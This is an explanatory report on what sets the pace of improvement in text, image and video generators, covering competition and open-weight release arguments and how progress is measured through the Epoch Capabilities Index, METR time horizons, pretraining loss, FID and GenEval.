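# What drives the pace of improvement in image, video and text generators

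## The generators, their makers and the three claims

A generator is a trained computer model that produces text, images or video from a prompt, usually a request in ordinary language. Generators have improved quickly since 2022. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which is based on people's votes between pairs of pictures, rates Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, at 455 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, from September 2026, at 1195. Leading text systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Video models have begun to reproduce how objects behave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy without training on that task.

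People who follow the industry often credit this speed to rivalry between companies or between countries, mainly the United States and China. Others credit the developers who let anyone download their models. Critics of this practice think it slows progress by making it less profitable to lead.

### How the generators work

All of these generators are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights or parameters. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable next time. To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most leading models use an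 architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw most on the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how more of the gains since early 2025 have come from this later training and from extra computing at the time of use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, depend on both.

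Most image and video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, a method called diffusion. Many recent ones use a variant called flow matching, which *PropFly* (2026) describes for video. In training, the developer blends a real clip x₀ with pure noise x₁ in a proportion t between 0 and 1, giving xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network receives the blend, t and the clip's caption, and estimates x₁ − x₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new clip, the software starts with noise alone at t = 1 and moves back towards t = 0 by following the network's estimates in reverse. At each step it can also compare the estimates with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, so that the result follows the prompt more closely.

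Generating video at full size would take a great deal of computation, so most systems work on a compressed version, as *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) explains. H3, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a current example. According to MiniMax, one component shrinks the video sixteenfold in height and width and fourfold in time. A transformer with 33 billion parameters predicts compressed video and sound together, and decoders turn these back into frames and stereo audio. Some image generators instead build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence.

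Four direct inputs make any of these models better:

- **Compute** is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. More of it allows larger models, longer training and more experiments.
- **Algorithms** are the methods of training and generation. Flow matching, for example, needs fewer steps per picture than older forms of diffusion, as the University of Virginia's *Image generation guide* (2026) explains.
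- **Data** are the texts, pictures and clips from which a model learns. The research organisation Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, a result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- **Research labour** is the work of the people who invent the methods, choose the data and run the experiments.

Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Rivalry between developers can change the pace of progress only by changing how many resources they use to build these systems, or how well they use those resources.

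### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, though the developer may keep the data and code private. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

In text, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has a permissive MIT licence, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is proprietary, according to Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In images, Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that OpenAI offers GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst through its API. In video, MiniMax's H3 is open-weight and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is closed.

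H3 is only partly open. MiniMax withheld the module that produces its highest resolution and the one that interprets complicated prompts. People in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea also need a separate licence to use the weights, though not to use the API. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes this restriction to unsettled regulation and a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. The company can filter what its own servers produce, but not what other people generate by running the weights themselves.

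Some companies release both open-weight and closed models. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026 but not those of the higher-rated Qwen-Image-3.0, which it had released in July. OpenAI's leading models are closed, but it also has an open-weight language model called gpt-oss-20b.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and who makes what

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, typically a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Few benchmarks suit images and video, where much depends on taste, so rankings of image and video models rely heavily on arena ratings. These are chess-style scores computed from people's blind choices between two models' outputs. The frontier is the best score any released model has reached by a given date, and the pace of progress is how much the frontier rises per unit of time.

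A model can improve a great deal without moving the frontier, which the leading model sets. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that the image generator MAI-Image-2.6 had gained 79 points over its predecessor in August 2026 but still ranked second. The gain brought Microsoft closer to the frontier.

The main developers in late 2026 are these:

| | Text | Images | Video |
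|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Google, Meta | Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Xiaomi | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Kuaishou (Kling), ByteDance, Alibaba, MiniMax |
| Elsewhere | Mistral (France) | Black Forest Labs (Germany) | Black Forest Labs (Germany), Lightricks (Israel) |

Who leads in text depends on the measure. On 22 November Arena (2026) had three versions of Google's Gemini 4 at the top, the best with a score of 1,527. Models from Meta and Anthropic were just behind, and none from OpenAI were in the first fifteen. Epoch AI's *Models* ranked an OpenAI model first and an Anthropic model second on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The rankings may differ partly because of timing, since the newest model in Epoch's top ten dates from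 3 September. But Arena's voters judge everyday chat, so they can prefer a model that is pleasant to talk to even if it isn't the best at hard problems.

OpenAI leads in images. Its models held the first three places in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in September, ahead of xAI and Microsoft, and it was still first in Arena's art category at the end of November. Chinese companies come closest to the top in video. On 1 December, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on Arena with a score of 1,541. The highest-ranked model from outside Google was Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, at 1,505, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 tied with xAI's model at 1,487. The highest-ranked open-weight video model, H3, was eleventh.

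### Three claims about what sets the pace

**Commercial rivalry speeds progress.** The company that reaches the next level of ability first can expect the largest share of customers and revenue. If it slows down, a rival gets that share instead. Each company therefore puts more into research than it would if they all had to keep to the same limit.

The economist Gan (2026) models this argument mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and each company counts only its own share of that loss. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists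 in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to spend half their compute on research, the share that produces this speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such fast progress, but not whether real companies respond to competition that strongly. The comparison is also extreme. In Gan's equations, halving the research share only delays arrival from 18 months to 22, because compute keeps growing. Delaying it to 69 months requires cutting research to less than 0.1% of compute. Ordinary differences in how hard companies compete would matter far less. The model does not deal specifically with image or video generators.

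**Competition between national blocs speeds progress.** Governments may see AI as a source of lasting military and economic advantage. A government that fears falling behind has reason to pay for research and computing, and to remove legal obstacles for its companies. This could add to the direct inputs even where no company expected a profit.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes this dynamic among the risks it covers. It describes companies or "state-like actors" that develop and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage. One of the experts added that such races increase lobbying for deregulation, which is one way national rivalry could affect the companies. The survey collected judgments about danger and did not measure whether national rivalry makes models improve faster. Its description also groups states with companies,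 but a test of this claim has to separate them, because American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry.

**Open weights speed progress, or slow it.** A developer who can download a strong model doesn't have to rebuild what it contains. The part of MiniMax's H3 that reads the prompt, for example, uses the weights of Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. Open models also put pressure on the leaders. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open models catch up, and this speeds up the whole market.

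The opposing argument is that the same copying slows innovation, because a company has less reason to pay for an expensive advance if others will soon offer something similar for less. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper. He acknowledges the worry about innovation but argues that competition tends to speed it up.

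Gan's model supports the slowdown argument, at least in an ideal case where every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so speed no longer wins the prize. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so each takes into account all the danger its research adds. Together these effects slow the companies to the pace of the common rule. But Gan points out that real releases come late and leave much out. An open-weight release may also omit the research behind the model entirely. Free weights could both help followers and discourage leaders, and the net effect would depend on which is stronger.

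### Four things that are easy to confuse

Reports of a "faster" AI industry can mean that the best models are improving faster, that companies are releasing models more often, that competitors' models are closer in quality, or that more people can use good models. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose that in January a company called Aster has the best model on some benchmark, with a score of 80, and its only rival, Birch, has one that scores 50. Over the year Aster releases four new versions, up from one the year before, and all of them score 80. In December Birch publishes the weights of a model that scores 78. The pace of progress that year was zero, because the best score was still 80. Yet releases became more frequent, the gap between the two companies shrank from 30 points to 2, and anyone with a suitable computer can now run a model almost as good as the best.

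The real record has similar mismatches. In May 2023 the best closed language model led the best open one by 174 points on Arena, according to Stanford HAI. The lead fell to 7 points by August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026 because new closed models had raised the frontier. The number of releases also reveals little about the pace of improvement. Among Google's video models, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash is rated 3 points above the original, while version 1.2 is rated 27 points above version 1.1. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, but that lag measures how quickly good models spread, not how quickly the best ones improve.

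Tunguz's cycle combines several of these claims. Closed models raise the frontier when they pull ahead, and the gap shrinks as open models catch up. Tunguz also claims that the whole market then moves faster. Showing this requires evidence that the leaders did more, or did it sooner, because someone was catching up. One of Tunguz's examples, a 50% cut in OpenAI's cost of running its models, makes AI cheaper to use but does not by itself raise the best score.

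## Measuring the pace of text generators

To find out whether the best text models improve faster at some times than at others, researchers need a scale that covers several years. A single benchmark seldom covers that long. Almost every model may score near zero when the benchmark is new, but a few years or even months later the leading models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them, a problem researchers call saturation.

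Researchers track improvement in text generators by combining many benchmarks into an index, measuring how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do, or measuring how well a model predicts text. The results below apply only to language models.

### From many benchmarks to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The usual formula for the chance of a correct answer is

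σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a = 1, the chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if θ − b is 1, and 88% if it is 2. The second unit adds fewer percentage points than the first, but every unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A question with a = 2 separates test-takers more sharply, so the chance is already 88% when θ − b is 1.

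Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's score in place of the chance of one correct answer. They worked as follows:

1. They gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out any model with three scores or fewer.
2. They set every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty to 0, and every slope (the a in the formula) to 1.
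3. A program adjusted all these numbers until the scores that the formula predicted came as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without this step the answer is not unique, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

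An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. A newer model scores 88%, so its ability is 2. The newer model also scores 27% on a hard benchmark. The formula gives 27% when ability is one unit below difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. The old and third models share no test, but they are now four units apart on one scale.

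Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI. These two scores are set by convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, and the index has no maximum. The two models were 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' fit, so one unit in the formula equals about 24 ECI points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five groups of benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

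Old scores change because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. If new results suggest that a benchmark is easier than it seemed, the estimated ability of every model that did well on it falls slightly, which affects the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks those models took. Only the two anchors stay fixed. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In its September 2026 data, the scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead. The December fit also included some older models with fewer scores, so new results may not explain the whole change.

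Such shifts are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8. The ECI is therefore a poor guide to which of two models with similar scores is better. It is more reliable for measuring the rate of improvement over several years, where errors in individual scores matter less.

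A comparison with an index built from different benchmarks supports this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) matched 118 model versions on both scales and found a correlation of 0.95. Between March 2024 and October 2026, the frontier rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the other index. The measured pace does not seem to depend much on the choice of benchmarks, at least among the kinds people usually include.

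### Has the frontier sped up?

The most careful test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon published by the research non-profit METR, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions.

Epoch tried fitting eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means a constant pace. One used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Another was a straight line that bent once, at the date that fitted best. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term, through quadratic, power and exponential curves, to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a specific date.

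A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early part of a series and measured how far its predictions missed the later scores. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which was to draw straight lines between successive records so that a burst of releases would not by itself look like faster progress.

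Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines fit best across them, with reasoning models making a single jump in performance and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves fit almost as well, so the study shows that progress became faster, but not by how much or whether it is still accelerating.

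WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is part of the mathematics index and was also one of the benchmarks used to fit the ECI.

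Epoch AI put the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The reasoning figure is based on 13 models that each set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning figure depends partly on the choice of GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and almost a year later the record was still only 126.5, so starting the trend line at GPT-4 includes this nearly flat period and makes the slope shallower.

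An earlier Epoch AI analysis went back to December 2021 and found a smaller contrast, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. It dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The 90% interval for that date is wide, from March 2023 to August 2024, but all of it falls before the release of those models.

The method may explain why the April date appears to count against the idea that the pace changed when reasoning models arrived. The December analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. If scores did jump in September 2024, such a fit has to start the steep line earlier to reach the higher level in time. If extended, the two lines in Epoch's later analysis cross in early February 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. An April date is therefore compatible with a jump in September, though it doesn't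 prove one happened.

The industry's frontier can hide differences between companies. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the ECI acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's, as its models improved faster and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models kept to their old slope until late 2025, then also sped up about twofold. On this reading, each company accelerated once, at a different time, and the frontier did not double its pace twice.

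METR estimated that progress on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but was uncertain about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The best public models have stayed close to their earlier trend. On 1 September 2026 the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, almost three points below Epoch AI's trend line, so the summer's results alone would have suggested a slowdown. By 16 September Epoch AI had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, on the trend line, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

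### How long the tasks would take a person

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR tries to measure ability in ordinary units with its time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, regardless of how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR wrote 228 tasks with automatic scoring and typically had about four software engineers attempt each one. It averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid attempts, and an expert's estimate took their place. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted the equation

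ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers estimated for each model. This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Take α = 3 and β = 0.5. The horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and on tasks of 256 minutes the model succeeds 27% of the time.

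METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Early in 2026 it released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons on the revised test doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for models from 2025 alone. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* reported that METR's February estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 122.6 days, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1. At that rate, horizons grow nearly eightfold each year.

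METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so this doubling time only describes models up to early 2026. Time horizons are hard to estimate when tasks are long. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes with an interval from 109 to 1,225. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR now uses another index, the MCI, alongside time horizons.

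METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more secure than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers, which would change the doubling time by making long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

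Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness in METR's equation, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

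The leading models passed through this easy stretch at about the time when progress seems to have sped up. In the METR figures that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December 2024. Some of the growth in those years may therefore have come more easily. But horizons kept growing quickly after the easy stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.5, eleven months later, the estimates imply a doubling about every four months. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, however, and at its lower end the doubling time would be more than seven months.

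The measured pace also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the horizon for 80% success rose quickly until the release of o3 in April 2025, then seemed to return to its earlier slope. If this holds up, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time was growing faster than the length they could complete reliably.

The time horizon and the ECI give similar estimates of the recent pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

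### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better for both measures, and neither requires exam questions or an answer key.

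OpenAI's chief scientist argues in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that progress in prediction is the measure to follow, because most AI techniques are ways of using an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on text from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training.

These figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

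Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, yet their ECI scores differ by 27 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison for GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Loss measures the model before that stage.

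| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Change dated to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2025 analysis (Epoch AI) | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
| ECI, September 2026 data (Epoch AI) | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | First reasoning models, September 2024 |
| Time horizon (*METR Time Horizons*) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 to 4 months | 2024 |
| Loss of OpenAI's models (Cotra and Denain) | Falling 0.022 a year | Falling 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

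Benchmarks sped up in 2024 without a matching change in OpenAI's loss, and in 2026 the loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's MCI did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers have proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas benchmark scores also depend on how much it gains from working at length. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual research.

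The loss figures have problems too. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing the tokenizer can hide an improvement unless the comparison corrects for it. The test also used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The sevenfold figure also describes only one company over a few months. The commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, in which case the rate may be a poor guide to the industry's pace.

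In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and objected to limits based on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, and so misses much of what makes a model capable. As Lorica summarises the post, a limit on pretraining would also give developers a reason to get more from reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

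Loss is good evidence about the pace of pretraining, but it is an incomplete record of past progress because it omits reinforcement learning. Someone who relied on loss alone would conclude that OpenAI's models hardly improved from 2023 to late 2025. How developers would respond to a limit does not affect how well loss records past progress.

### Faulty questions and training for the test

If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, even a perfect model will normally score no more than 90%. With a slope of 1, the item-response formula converts that score to an ability only 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and later models will normally be rated no higher. Progress then seems to stop on that benchmark, though it may be continuing elsewhere. Lucky guesses, by contrast, make weak models look better than they are.

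Benchmark scores can be adjusted for guessing and for ceilings below 100%. For WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided by the gap between that score and the highest attainable one. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. Combining many benchmarks also helps, because a model that has reached the ceiling of one can still improve on a harder one. However, difficulty estimates are less reliable for the hardest benchmarks than for those in the middle of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet.

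Automatic scoring can also accept bad work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software repairs, and a repair passes if the program's tests succeed. METR reports in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the passing repairs by recent AI agents. High scores therefore overstate how useful the agents are. They also overstate the pace of improvement if the rejected share has grown. If it was always half, usable work has grown in proportion to the scores.

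Developers can also train their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI too high for some models, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. To guard against developers publishing only their flattering results, Epoch runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. But a model trained for a particular test would score just as well when Epoch ran the test.

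Ho and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark training by comparing models' real scores with the ones their formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Some Gemini models showed the reverse. These differences could come from legitimate specialisation, since a company may want its model to be good at code. A constant amount of benchmark training would have little effect on the measured pace of improvement, but an increase would make progress look faster than it was. None of these studies measures whether benchmark training has increased.

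The evidence that progress sped up comes mostly from mathematics and code. Epoch AI warns that the three measures in which it found acceleration rely heavily on these subjects, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. METR's time horizons are based on software tasks, and OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. The evidence is therefore strong for work that a machine can check, but much weaker for essays, advice or fiction, where arena ratings are often the only regular measure.

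Even for work that can be checked, the leading model can differ by subject. GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics version of the ECI in September 2026 with a score of 170. It scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch AI.

### Does capability have a unit?

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that ability has no natural unit, so the vertical axis of a progress chart would be partly an invention even if every benchmark were perfect. Suppose your chance of beating someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The formula counts each rise as a gain of one unit, but you may not have learned the same amount of mathematics each time. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

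Replacing every ability θ with e^θ, and adjusting the formula to match, leaves all the predicted scores the same, but a frontier that rose in a straight line now rises exponentially. No benchmark result could show which scale is correct. Loss has the same problem, because equal reductions in loss need not be equal gains in intelligence. A time horizon in minutes measures the task rather than the model's ability, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that a doubling of the horizon can mean different amounts of improvement.

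Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values and slopes mean nothing by themselves, but holds that changes in slope show faster or slower progress. This is right for a sudden change. If the slope doubles on a certain day, the frontier is at the same height just before and just after, so any smooth relabelling of the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor, and the later slope is still twice the earlier one. But the right relabelling can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

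Epoch's two trend lines fall between these cases. They include a jump, and they cover mostly different parts of the scale, roughly 123 to 136 for non-reasoning models and 137 to 162 for reasoning models. The rates of 6 and 14 points a year would represent equal improvement only if a point in the upper range represented less than half as much improvement as a point in the lower one. A distortion that large is possible, but there is no obvious sign of it in Ho and colleagues' finding that ability on their scale tracked the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85.

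The essay questions this kind of support because people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests are not independent of the models they measure. The trends in the ECI and the time horizon might both have steepened in 2024 because the available tests shared a fault, in which case their agreement would confirm only that shared fault. The straight line for WeirdML fits this suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers had not trained for tasks of that kind.

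Dates are a safer measure of progress than rates of improvement. Changing the spacing of a scale doesn't affect which model first reached a given level, or how many months passed before another matched it, but any claim that progress became twice as fast depends on that spacing.

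## Measuring the pace of image and video generators

Most text benchmarks have an answer key, so a program can check a model's answers. Image generators can't be scored this way, because thousands of different pictures would satisfy a prompt for a fox reading a newspaper in the rain, and people would disagree about which is best. Researchers therefore measure how closely a batch of generated pictures resembles real photographs, whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, or which of two pictures people prefer. A generator can improve on one of these measures without improving on another.

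### Distance from real photographs

For years the usual measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers that summarise its content. Researchers do this for a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures, treat each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points, and calculate

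FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe their spread, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means the centres and spreads match.

With a single number per picture, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated pictures have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that made the same excellent picture every time would have a standard deviation of 0, so it would get a poor score for lack of variety even if its mean were right.

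FID compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't measure whether individual pictures match their prompts. A generator that drew cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats could still get a perfect score. The Inception network was also trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which makes it poorly suited to detecting errors such as a sixth finger or a misspelt sign.

FID scores eventually began to contradict people's judgment. When Podell and colleagues presented Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, its FID was worse than that of two older versions of Stable Diffusion, although people clearly preferred its pictures. It also leads in votes collected by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 677, compared with 548 for version 2.1 and 455 for version 1.5. Anyone tracking the pace by FID would have recorded a decline. Measuring FID can also be expensive. Researchers commonly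 generate 30,000 pictures for one score, which would cost about $6,300 at OpenAI's price for GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst.

### Does the picture follow the prompt?

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt designed *GenEval* (2023) to check whether each picture shows what its prompt asks for. It has 553 short prompts that ask for one object, two objects, a certain number of objects, a colour, a position, or two objects of different colours. An object detector, a program that finds and names things in pictures, draws a box around everything it recognises. If the prompt asks for three clocks, the detector has to find exactly three. If it asks for a dog to the left of a chair, the dog's box has to be to the left of the chair's. A picture passes only if it gets every detail of the prompt right.

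Stable Diffusion XL scored 55% on GenEval. In August 2025, Alibaba reported 91% for Qwen-Image after a round of reinforcement learning, so later models could gain at most nine points. But image generators have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis rates Qwen-Image at 888 and the best model of September 2026 at 1195. By the formula explained below, voters would choose the newer model's picture about 85% of the time.

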